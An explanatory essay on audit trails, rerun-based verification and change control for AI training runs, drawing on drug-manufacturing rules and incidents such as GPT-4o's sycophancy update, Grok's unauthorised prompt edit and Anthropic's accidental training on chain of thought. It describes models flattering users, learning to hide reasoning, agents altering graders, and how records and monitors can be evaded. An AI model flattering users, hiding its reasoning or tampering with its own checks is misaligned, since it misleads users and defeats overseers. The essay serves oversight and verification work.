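Training software automatically records a great deal of telemetry, the engineers' term for measurements such as the loss, the training speed and the temperature of the chips. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, finished pretraining a model with 535 billion parameters on November 5, 2026. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) gives a total of 18 trillion tokens at 46.1 million per step, or about 390,000 steps. Logging 200 measurements at each step would produce 78 million numbers.

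Even with all those numbers, a reader might not be able to explain a single decision. A loss curve can show that training jumped back 1,000 steps, but not who rolled it back or why. International guidance for safety laboratories, quoted in slides by the Danish Medicines Agency (2024), limits the audit trail to what is relevant to reconstructing the activity. In *Events in an Audit Trail and Determination of GMP-Relevant Data*, experts from industry and inspectorates include changes to critical data, operators' interventions, and critical alarms acknowledged by a user among the events to record.

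The audit trail should include people's responses to telemetry alarms. Under the draft, a user who acknowledges a critical alarm has to add a comment explaining why. An engineer should likewise have to explain their response to a sudden jump in the loss, because letting the run continue is as much a decision as stopping it.

Telemetry is also a useful check on the audit trail. If the step counter falls from 41,340 to 41,000 and the trail has no entry for a restart, an entry is missing.

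### The run record

The table lists what a developer would need to record to meet these standards.

| Part of the run | What to record | What could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | The exact code that ran, including unofficial local edits | A fix that some machines never received |
| Configuration | Every setting, with old and new values for each change | A safeguard that someone switched off midway |
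| Data manifest | Hashes of the files that the run actually loaded | An outdated copy of a corrected dataset |
| Random seeds | Each seed and any change to it | A change in the order of the data |
| Hardware | The type and number of chips, and every change | A smaller batch size after some chips became unavailable |
| Restarts | The checkpoint used, and what triggered the restart | How often training failed |
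| Manual interventions | Who did what, when and why | Skipped data |
| Rewards and graders | The version of each scorer, and the steps at which it was in use | Attempts that a faulty grader scored |
| Abandoned branches | Where each began and ended, its results, and why it stopped | The attempts before the one that the developer kept |
| Checkpoint hashes | A hash of every checkpoint, including those deleted later | A swap of one checkpoint for another |
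| Approvals | Who approved which exact version, and on what evidence | The release of a version that nobody approved |

Software can record most of this automatically, but people have to supply the approvals and many of the reasons. A developer that can't keep thousands of checkpoints can keep a 32-byte hash of each one and use it later to prove that a surviving copy is genuine. Hashes also help meet the draft's requirement that a signed record either be protected from changes or appear unsigned if changed. If an approver signs the hash of a configuration file, the signature will no longer match the file once someone edits it.

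### One restart

Suppose a model trains on 4 million tokens per step, and the software numbers each step's data as a block. At step 41,320 the loss jumps from 1.9 to 4.6. The engineer on duty stops the run at step 41,340, suspects a patch of damaged text, and goes back to the checkpoint from step 41,000. The run repeats the first 300 blocks, skips the next 100 and carries on. The entry might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

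| Field | Entry 212 |
|---|---|
| Who | Engineer A, on duty, using a personal account |
| When | November 14, 2026, 03:12 UTC |
| Starting checkpoint | Old: step 41,340. New: step 41,000, hash 7c1e… |
| Data | Old: continue from block 41,341. New: blocks 41,001 to 41,300, then 41,401 onwards |
| Skipped | 100 blocks, or 400 million tokens |
| Why | Loss jumped at step 41,320; suspected damaged text |
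| Abandoned branch | Steps 41,001 to 41,340; telemetry and last checkpoint kept for review |
| Unchanged | Code, other settings, seeds and hardware |
| Approved by | Engineer B, 03:10 UTC |
| Hash of entry 211 | 9f2c… |
| Hash of this entry | 41d8… |

The last two fields link the entries into a hash chain. The software calculates each hash from the entry's contents together with the hash of the previous entry:

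*h*ₙ = H(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

where H is the hash function. Suppose that six months later somebody changes "100 blocks" to "10 blocks". Entry 212 now has a different hash, but entry 213 still gives 41d8… as the hash of the entry before it. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. Deleting an entry from the middle, inserting one or swapping two also breaks the chain.

But a careful forger could recalculate every hash from entry 212 onwards. For a log of a few thousand entries, this takes a computer less than a second, and the new chain is consistent. Someone beyond the forger's reach therefore needs a copy of a recent hash. If the developer sends its latest hash to an outside body every midnight, the forged chain won't match the hashes already sent. The outside body could also tell if someone had cut entries off the end, which leaves a shorter but consistent chain. Entries made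 since the last midnight could still be tampered with.

A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was false from the start or that an event was never entered. If Engineer A skipped those blocks for some other reason and wrote "suspected damaged text", the chain would preserve the false reason. A reviewer needs other evidence, such as the skipped text, which should still be in storage. The reviewer can also reconcile the log with the computing bill, as a factory reconciles its lactose. If the bill covers 50,340 steps and the log accounts for 50,000, 340 steps are missing from the log. An outsider could also re-run part of the training, at considerable cost.

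### Meta's logbook

In 2022 Meta published the daily log of its training run for OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters that roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced that Meta was releasing all its notes on the model's development, including the full logbook, so that other researchers could build on the work. The logbook has 114 pages and covers months of round-the-clock work by nine people, according to the forum post *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*.

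Nobody could work out the history of the OPT-175B training run from the finished model. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures on the 992 chips led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. *OPT-175B*, a web page about the run, estimates that the training job was running only 52% to 59% of the time. When the loss went out of control, engineers lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier checkpoint. They also tightened a limit on the size of updates, tried a different training algorithm and then abandoned it, and moved to a newer version of the training software partway through.

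The logbook is much more candid than a typical published account of training, but it would be a weak audit trail. People wrote it by hand, and it is a PDF, so readers can't sort its entries by type of change. Zhang and colleagues had to estimate the number of automatic restarts (more than 70) by comparing the number of machines replaced with the number of manual restarts, whereas an audit trail would have recorded the exact number. European inspectors do tolerate handwritten records of changes in older drug-making systems. According to *How to handle Legacy Systems if no Audit Trail is available*, PIC/S accepts them if they work as well as a full audit trail, but only until a system that has one becomes available.

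### Marin's public record

Marin, which began at Stanford in 2024 and is now part of Open Athena, comes closer. It documents its whole 535-billion-parameter run on GitHub (Hall, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, 2026). Its training software logs settings, code versions, datasets and results, according to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). The team also publishes a forecast of the loss before each big run and streams the run live. The forecast works like the expected yield in a batch record, because a large departure from it is a sign to outsiders that something may have gone wrong. In two earlier runs, the loss ended within 1% of its target.

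*Levanter* (Hall, Zhou and Liang, 2023) describes Marin's training software as deterministic to the last bit, even after an interruption. If that holds on the hardware in use, an ordinary restart after a crash doesn't affect the model, and a reviewer can concentrate on restarts where someone changed something.

Marin's retrospective on an earlier model with 32 billion parameters is the best evidence of what Marin records. The loss kept spiking during training, so at about step 72,200 the team added a filter to limit unusually large updates. Someone accidentally switched the filter off for a few thousand steps between roughly 74,000 and 80,000, which may have contributed to the severe instability that followed. The retrospective doesn't give the exact steps or name the person. Under the draft Annex 11, the software would have recorded both and asked for a reason, which might have been enough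 to alert that person to the mistake.

The team tried twice to rescue the run from the checkpoint at step 80,000, abandoned both attempts, and succeeded with a third that changed the model's design. Later it discarded a final stage of 32,000 steps, about 1.07 trillion tokens, and repeated it from step 160,000, partly because the training data contained questions from a mathematics test. Marin had already corrected the code that prepared the data, but the computing cluster still held an older copy. A log that listed only the code version would have been misleading, so a data manifest should contain hashes of the files that the run loaded.

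Marin's published total of 6.437 trillion training tokens excludes all this discarded work. But the retrospective lists the abandoned branches and links each to a public discussion page, so readers can see what the team tried and why it stopped. The FDA wants much the same for aborted injections.

Marin's records are still scattered, and their authors can change them. Its pages of metrics often refer the reader to GitHub "for narrative". *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that the information needed to reproduce Snowball, a newer model, is spread across GitHub and the chat service Discord. Users can edit or delete their own messages on both. A script compiles Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, but a person then curates the list. A quiet edit would be risky because the public is watching. A company that keeps its training secret has no such audience, so it needs the locked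 log and the outside copy of the hashes more than Marin does.

### When nobody pressed the button

The draft Annex 11 requires the audit trail to log "all manual user interactions", and the FDA also limited Part 11's audit trail to human actions. In AI training, software often intervenes instead. According to a talk by sam.onl (2026), Meta's Llama 3 405B training run had 419 failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, and automation handled 99% of the recoveries. Hall reports that Marin hasn't needed a pager system for its on-call staff. An audit trail limited to manual actions would omit nearly all of the Llama recoveries.

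Scripts are easier to audit than AI agents because they follow the rules their authors wrote. A developer can review a script once, and each log entry can then record the approved version and what triggered the script. An AI agent is less predictable. If an engineer tells it to keep the run healthy, it might lower the learning rate, rewrite a data filter or alter a grader.

Somebody still has to answer for a change made by an agent, and the most sensible choice is whoever gave the agent permission to make that kind of change without asking. This person could have refused, and will have a reason to keep the permission narrow. The engineer who started the agent is easy to identify but may not have expected it to change the grader. A person who approves each change is a better candidate, but will soon stop reading them if the agent proposes a hundred an hour. Changes to graders, the data mix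 or safety tests should wait for a named engineer's approval.

The log also has to distinguish the agent's actions from those of people. The draft treats a shared account that can change data as a violation of data integrity, so an agent shouldn't work under an engineer's login. It should have its own account, and each entry should record the model's version, the agent's instructions and the person responsible for the agent. The "why" field is less reliable for an agent, which can produce a fluent reason whether or not it explains what the agent did, so the developer should also keep the agent's full transcript. Like the engineers, the agent should have no administrator rights over the log.

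### Logs too large to read

Drug companies can't read every entry either. The draft says that reviewing them all may not be effective, and recommends targeting reviews by risk. Reviewers should look for repeated work, errors, omissions and unauthorised departures from the process, and above all verify the reasons for changes. *Executing the Audit Trail Review* says that laboratories usually give reviewers a checklist.

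A checklist for a training run could include every change to a grader, every restart from anything but the latest checkpoint, entries with no reason or approver, and gaps between the audit trail and the telemetry. Software can flag all of these. A person outside the training team would then read the flagged entries, plus a random sample of the rest to learn what the software misses. This is manageable for pretraining, because even a troubled run may have only a few hundred entries that matter.

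Under the draft, the firm should generally finish the review before it releases the batch, while the FDA's rules require some records to be reviewed after each significant production step. AI developers would do well to follow the FDA's pattern. If a reviewer discovers just before release that an intervention in the second week of pretraining was bad, the developer will be under great pressure to ignore it. The ends of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are natural points for a review.

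Reinforcement learning is much harder to review, because the evidence includes the model's own attempts at its tasks. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for security incidents. At one minute each, reading them would take one person about 4,000 years of full-time work, so other models have to do most of the reading. OpenAI reports in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

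The draft encourages firms to use tools for reviews, but it also calls for reviewers to be independent of the work. A monitor built from the same model it watches may have the same blind spots. Developers can test the monitor on planted cases, as they would a data filter, but they also have to check how people respond to its warnings. People may dismiss correct warnings, as some did at Anthropic. The audit trail should therefore also record every dismissed warning and every change to the monitor's settings, with the name of the person responsible and the reason.

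## Can an outsider check training records without trusting the developer?

Drug inspectors can check a firm's records against other evidence. Drug makers keep samples of their batches, which a laboratory can retest, and inspectors can examine the equipment and question the staff. At Ranbaxy, inspectors found refrigerators full of samples that were not identified in the logbooks. An AI developer also has equipment and staff, but an outsider can learn little about training by looking at the chips.

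Training has one advantage over drug making because each step is a calculation. An outsider with the same checkpoint, data and settings should be able to repeat a step and get the same result, while no factory can remake a batch of tablets that exactly. A checkpoint is a little like a retained sample, and an outsider with two checkpoints can test the record of the training between them by repeating those steps.

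### Rerunning part of the run

Rerunning everything would cost about as much as the original training. A government that did this for every model would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out. A verifier can rerun a random sample instead:

1. The developer divides the run into segments of, say, 100 steps. It saves a checkpoint at the end of each segment and hashes it, along with the code, settings and data order. When training ends, it sends the verifier one hash that covers all of these, so it can't change them later.
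2. The verifier then picks segments at random. If the developer knew the choice beforehand, it could keep honest records for those segments alone. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, propose using a public source of random numbers that neither side controls.
3. For each chosen segment, the developer hands over the starting checkpoint, data and code, and the verifier checks them against the hashes. The model's parameters aren't enough. The checkpoint also needs the running averages that set the size of the next update, the state of the random number generator, and the position in the data.
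4. The verifier reruns the segment and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The verifier should also check both ends of the run. The last checkpoint has to match the released model, and the first has to be random. Otherwise the developer could start from a model it had secretly trained on something else, and every segment would still pass. To address this, Choi and colleagues calculate the random seed from a hash of the dataset, so altering one document changes both the starting point and the data order.

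### The odds of catching a false record

If the developer falsified a share *f* of the segments and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 100 of a training run's 10,000 segments are false, a verifier who reruns about 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one, as with the filter for test questions, and repeats only 3% of the training. If ten segments are false, the same number of checks gives a 26% chance. If one is false, the chance is 3%, and the verifier would have to rerun 9,500 segments to raise it to 95%.

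Checking the segments after a false one doesn't detect the falsification, because they start from the altered checkpoint and all pass if the developer trained honestly from there.

These odds matter because a small amount of data can change a model, as the experiments with 250 poisoned documents showed. If a developer scattered 250 undeclared documents at random, it would falsify nearly 2.5% of the segments, and 300 checks would almost certainly find one. If it put them all in one segment, the risk of being caught would be only 3%. Grouping them might weaken the attack, but the developer could test that on a small model first. Random reruns are therefore likely to catch a developer that used an undeclared dataset throughout training, but would probably miss one brief insertion. A 3% risk may still deter a company if getting caught would ruin it.

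The verifier can try to improve the odds by concentrating on steps with unusual telemetry. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by jumps in the loss and by the size of the parameter updates. In 200-step fine-tuning runs of a model with 7 billion parameters, the top-ranked group contained 9 of the 15 steps in which they had altered the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped the update. On a smaller model, this method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates. When the top group contained no skipped updates, the audit took 38% longer than with purely random checks. A dishonest developer also writes its own telemetry and could smooth out anything suspicious, so some checks should always be random.

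### Why an honest rerun may not match

The comparison in the last step is harder than it sounds, because computers round after almost every calculation, and the order of a sum can change the answer. In a common 16-bit format the largest number is 65,504, and the next one down is 32 lower. So

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the format cannot store −65,503 and rounds it back to −65,504. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar sum that comes to 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. Different chips split long sums differently among thousands of parallel threads, and delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of addition. The differences build up over a run, so honestly repeating a run can produce a different model.

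Early schemes for checking training records accepted approximate matches. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed that trainers keep checkpoints and data records as evidence that they had done the work of training a model. The verifier reran some of the steps and allowed a tolerance for numerical noise. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) formally defines this tolerance as larger than the noise but much smaller than the gap between separate runs. Researchers soon found ways to forge such evidence, such as starting with parameters already close to the target or constructing training data that pushed the model towards it.

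Choi and colleagues' defence against forged starting points is part of their broader scheme, Proof-of-Training-Data. The scheme also relies on a model's brief memorisation of what it has just seen. Right after a segment, the model predicts that segment's text better than comparable text it hasn't trained on, and the advantage then fades. The verifier can test every checkpoint for this using 1% of the data, which takes about 1.3% of the original training compute in total. In experiments with models of up to 1 billion parameters, the test exposed invented checkpoints and spliced-together runs. The test can't detect undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for, and the scheme as a whole still misses small additions and backdoors.

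### The price of an exact match

If honest reruns matched exactly, the verifier wouldn't need a tolerance that forgers could exploit. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that produced exact matches across three types of Nvidia chip. The trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded in close cases so that the auditor can round the same way. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The largest model had 117 million parameters.

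In their scheme, an auditor repeats the whole run. If its final hash differs from the trainer's, the two search their hash trees for the first step where they disagree, and a judge reruns only that part. The scheme works if at least one auditor is honest. *Verde* (2025) uses a similar method to settle disputes between several companies that train the same model. Repeating the training at least doubles the total cost.

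The company Gensyn has since trained a model that anyone can check. It has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every sum in a run on 48 chips, so that an outsider can repeat any step on a single Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and match it to the last bit. On the full cluster, the training software was about five times slower than an optimised standard version, and nearly seven times slower when it also computed a hash at every step, as it did in this run. Even that speed required 8-bit arithmetic, which made the loss drift about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit run.

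Gensyn describes the final hash as definitive proof that the model was trained as declared, but this holds only if someone checks every one of the roughly 85,000 training steps. Volunteers who picked steps at random would need about a million checks on average to cover them all, so Gensyn would do better to assign the steps.

Most of the slowdown comes from making different kinds of hardware produce the same results. Repeating a result exactly on the same kind of chip now slows training much less than it did. In January, *DASH* (2026) reported that a widely used program for attention, a central calculation in most language models, could lose up to 37.9% of its speed in one stage when it had to be deterministic. By September, *FoldAttention* (2026) had brought a complete deterministic training step for a model with 1 billion parameters within 0.5% of normal speed, and three short runs ended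 with identical parameters. A verifier using this approach would need the same kind of chip as the developer, or a way to imitate it. Badash and colleagues can reproduce Nvidia's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor without slowing the developer, but a full rerun includes other operations, and ordinary processors are far slower at this work.

Reinforcement learning is harder to check. Choi and colleagues' scheme doesn't cover it, because nobody knows the data in advance. Exact replay can check it in principle, if the model also generates text deterministically. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers cut the speed penalty for deterministic generation from about 61.5% to 34%, and extended their method to make reinforcement learning fully reproducible. Tasks that use live websites would still be hard to replay, because the sites may have changed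 by the time of the audit.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves most of the checking to the developer's own machines. Its software fingerprints the model at every update and occasionally replays a step, producing a record that outsiders can check with little computation. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, the software added at most 19% to training time. But the fast version depends on a scrambled program that the developer supposedly can't forge or modify, even though it runs on the developer's computers. That may be good enough for academic leaderboards, but a frontier developer has the staff to attack the program and much more to gain from doing so.

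### Proofs that keep the model secret

To rerun a segment, a verifier needs the developer's data and parameters, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest rerunning the segment on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer doesn't have to hand over the data and parameters at all. This is a cryptographic method for proving that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs.

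The developer first commits to the model and data with short fingerprints. It then rewrites the training step as a huge set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. The verifier can check the proof in seconds or less, but producing it is slow because the proof has to account for every intermediate value and uses arithmetic that AI chips aren't built for. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning (not full training) takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The survey also lists *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* at 17 to 31 seconds a step, but gives no model size for comparison.

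If proving takes 1,000 times as long as training, proving a 90-day run on the same chips would take almost 250 years. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a way to prove the finished model's test score. The developer commits to the parameters before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves what score the model gets. The paper estimates that this proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, based on adding up benchmarks of the main operations. The proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model, but a regulator worried about dangerous abilities may find a trustworthy test score more useful than a verified training history.

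### Signatures from the hardware

Some processors and AI chips can run programs in a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the hardware hashes the software loaded there and signs the hash with a built-in key, and an outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's help. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an early product that also signs the code and data loaded later for training, though only on a single machine.

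*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that a developer might use this evidence to show a regulator that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, or that it didn't train on a banned dataset. The second is much harder to show, because signatures from one set of chips don't reveal what the developer did on others.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attests to training, fine-tuning and evaluation on Intel and Nvidia hardware, with less than 11% overhead for common operations. Training on several chips used to have far more overhead, because the chips have to encrypt everything they send each other. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found an average slowdown of 8.68 times on four chips, or 3.03 times after tuning. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance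 on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured an overhead of 10% to 13% with 16-bit arithmetic and 24% with 8-bit on eight of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, and the two studies used different set-ups, but the improvement is large.

All eight chips were in one machine, unlike those in a frontier run. The protected mode blocks the fast direct link that chips normally use to exchange data between machines, and the study did not measure how much slower training becomes without it.

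This hardware is mainly meant to protect a customer's data from whoever operates the computer, but an auditor has to guard against the developer, who may own the building and can open the case. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks such as tapping the memory connections or swapping chips. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the guarantees fail if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one chip. Attestation would be more convincing if an outside company ran the data centre, or if inspectors could check the machines for tampering.

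### Signing the finished model

Model signing solves the smaller problem of checking that released files are genuine. The developer signs a hash of the files with a private key, and anyone who has the files can check the signature. This doesn't verify how the model was trained, so a developer can also sign a model with a false training history. Customers who use a model over the internet never receive the files, so they can't check the signature.

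A signature still helps connect the released model to the last checkpoint in the training record. If the developer compressed the model before release, its hash will differ from the checkpoint's, and the record has to include the compression step so that a verifier can repeat it.

None of the training experiments here used a frontier model. The largest, a speed test, used a model less than a tenth the size of Marin's.

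| Method | What it proves | What it assumes | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reruns | The chosen segments match the record | The verifier can get the data, the checkpoints and suitable chips | 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning |
| Memorisation tests | The model probably trained on most of the declared data | Models briefly memorise new data | 1 billion |
| A full rerun with a judge | Where a false result first appears | At least one auditor is honest | 117 million |
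| Training witnesses | The record of updates is probably genuine | The developer can't forge the checking program | 2 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Each proved step followed the declared calculation | The cryptography is sound | 13 billion, single fine-tuning steps |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | The committed model got that score | The cryptography is sound | 13 billion, estimated from parts |
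| Hardware attestation | Which software and data the chips loaded | The chip makers are trustworthy and nobody tampered with the hardware | About 43 billion, for speed only |
| Model signing | The files came from the key's holder, unchanged | The key is safe | Any size, since it signs only a hash |

### What a perfect match can't reveal

A developer that openly lists a poisoned dataset will pass every rerun of its training, because it did train on that data. Xia and colleagues' system does not cover this case, so someone still has to read the data or test the model to find the poisoning.

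A developer could also train five models, keep the one it likes and submit only that model's record, which would be accurate. Rerunning segments of the recorded training can't reveal the other four models, just as retesting a retained tablet can't reveal a batch the factory made and threw away. A verifier would have to compare the record with the developer's total computing use and ask the engineers what else they trained to find the missing models.

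## How should changes to a model be controlled, and errors in training investigated?

A training record may pass every rerun and still describe a bad decision or an unnoticed mistake. Drug makers review planned changes through a procedure called change control and investigate unplanned deviations through a separate one. Developers could use both procedures for AI models, although some of the steps would have missed several well-known AI failures.

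### Ten minutes in the mixer

Suppose a factory mixes its tablet powder for 15 minutes, and the production manager wants to cut this to 10. The manager files a request describing the change and the reason for it. Specialists then assess the impact. Shorter mixing might spread the active ingredient unevenly, leaving some tablets too strong and others too weak. The specialists write a test plan and set the pass mark in advance. They might make three trial batches and test tablets from the start, middle and end of each.

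The quality unit, which doesn't answer to the production manager, approves or rejects the change. If it approves, the factory updates the instructions, trains the operators, and records the first batch made with the new time. A few months later, someone checks that the tablets are as uniform as before.

The European Commission's draft Annex 11 requires controlled procedures for changes to computers, including their settings, hardware and operating systems. If a significant change could affect product quality, patients or data integrity, the firm must validate the system again.

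Now suppose nobody asked for shorter mixing, but a power cut reset the timer and three batches were mixed for only 10 minutes. Under the draft, the firm must record every deviation and investigate the significant ones to find the root cause and any effect on the product. In this example, the firm would hold back any of the three batches still in the warehouse and test retained samples of the rest. It would then take corrective and preventive action (CAPA), such as fitting a timer that keeps its setting without power.

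The firm also has to verify that the CAPA worked, perhaps by cutting the power and looking at the timer. If the investigator had blamed the operator for not noticing and ordered more training, this check would have exposed the mistake.

### When the model stays the same

PIC/S's *Annex 22*, the draft on AI in drug factories, covers models in critical jobs, such as a camera system that rejects cracked vials. It excludes language models, but its section on operation would suit them too. A firm must put the model, the system around it and the whole process under change control before use. It must assess any change to these, decide whether to retest the model, and fully justify any decision not to. Changes to the objects the model examines count too, so if a supplier starts to deliver vials in darker glass, the firm must consider whether the model can still detect cracks.

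The draft also calls for effective measures to detect unauthorised changes, and for regular monitoring of the model's performance and inputs. Monitoring matters because some changes, such as a lamp slowly growing dim, happen without anyone requesting them. The wording may still change, since the draft drew about 1,300 comments, and EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* gathered more expert opinion on it in mid-2026.

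In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Bhandari describes an AI tool that underrated deviations at a packaging site. The tool's use had changed, although nobody had altered the model. Bhandari's client now requires a formal change and an assessment before using the tool at any site it wasn't trained on. The error was worse because firms have to investigate only significant deviations, so an event that the tool wrongly rated "low" might have escaped a proper investigation.

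AI developers make a similar change when they connect a chat model to a user's email. The model's parameters stay the same, but tests of how it chats are weak evidence of what it will do when it can send messages.

### Approving changes in advance

The makers of AI medical devices often want to retrain them on new data, but a significant change to a device generally requires a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for specific future changes at the outset. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It keeps the three parts described in the FDA's 2024 version:

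- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each one, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

A manufacturer might plan to retrain its software on more scans of the same kind, or to make it work with another company's scanner. The changes must stay within the device's intended use, and the FDA recommends that the plan contain a limited number of specific changes. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says the manufacturer must carry them out exactly as the plan prescribes. Under the 2024 text, departing from the plan would generally make the device legally adulterated.

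The manufacturer should test the changes individually and together, and compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. The comparison with the original guards against slow decline. If every update could be 1% less accurate than the last, ten updates could cut accuracy by almost 10%, because

0.99^10 ≈ 0.904

and no single update would look bad. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it has to record the failure and abandon the change. It may test again if an investigation shows that the failure had nothing to do with the plan.

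The MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, supports such plans, but its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* notes that UK device law does not yet formally include them.

An AI developer could write a plan of this kind for routine updates, such as adding newer documents from sources it already uses. Such a plan would be much less reliable for a new reward signal, because the developer would have to guess which behaviours might change before writing tests for them.

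### A reward for being agreeable

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

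OpenAI also tested the combined model, so a rule requiring such tests would have made no difference. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. But the company's measures in such trials include thumbs-up ratings, and training had just taught the model to earn them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

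An impact assessment was probably the best chance to stop the update. If someone had asked what else a thumbs-up might reward, flattery would have been an obvious answer, and the test plan could have covered it. An independent approver might not have helped much, since the scores were good and the testers' objections were vague. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when the evidence is qualitative.

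The check after release did catch the problem. OpenAI started the rollout on a Thursday and could see what was wrong by Sunday. It edited the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It hadn't announced the update beforehand because it expected the effects to be subtle. Under the draft Annex 11, a drug maker's contract with a software vendor should cover how the vendor releases new versions and whether the drug maker can test them first. Any business that depends on another company's AI model would benefit from the same clause.

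Developers can't test every combination of changes, because even ten changes can combine in 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 ways. A developer could instead test each change alone and all ten together. If the combined version fails, the developer could test ten more versions that each leave out one change. This would often identify the change responsible, but it means training 21 models, so the developer would probably have to use small ones.

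### The edit at 3:15 in the morning

At about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's statement that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that one user had asked about a baseball player's salary.

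xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but someone had got around it, as the company admitted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). A better test plan would have been no use, because whoever skipped the review would have skipped the tests too. The servers should have refused to load any prompt whose hash a second person hadn't signed. As a backup, a separate program could compare the running prompt with the approved one every minute, which would meet the draft Annex 22's requirement to detect unauthorised changes.

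This was the second such incident. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February. A drug inspector would want to know what CAPA followed the first incident and whether anyone had tried to bypass it.

Within hours of the May edit, someone deleted many of Grok's replies. Removing them from public view was reasonable, but an investigator would need copies to work out how many people had seen them. xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved. xAI also began to publish its prompts. Outsiders can now criticise them but can't confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

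In July, xAI itself changed Grok's instructions, telling the chatbot to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported the complaints that followed. Neither the signed hash nor the monitor would have flagged this change, because the company had authorised it. To catch it, xAI would have needed to test the prompt on contested political questions and give someone outside the product team the power to reject it.

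### Reasoning that the graders shouldn't have seen

After some training errors, a model still seems to behave normally. One example is accidental training on a model's chain of thought, which Anthropic tries to avoid because the model could learn to hide its real reasoning.

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety group Redwood Research examined Anthropic's disclosures of training errors. One technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training.

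Tests of the model's answers would probably have passed both errors. So would a reviewer who approved each new training task without checking exactly what text its grader received. Redwood argues that an inspection of 100 random examples of that text would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of them contained reasoning, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.92^100 ≈ 0.9998

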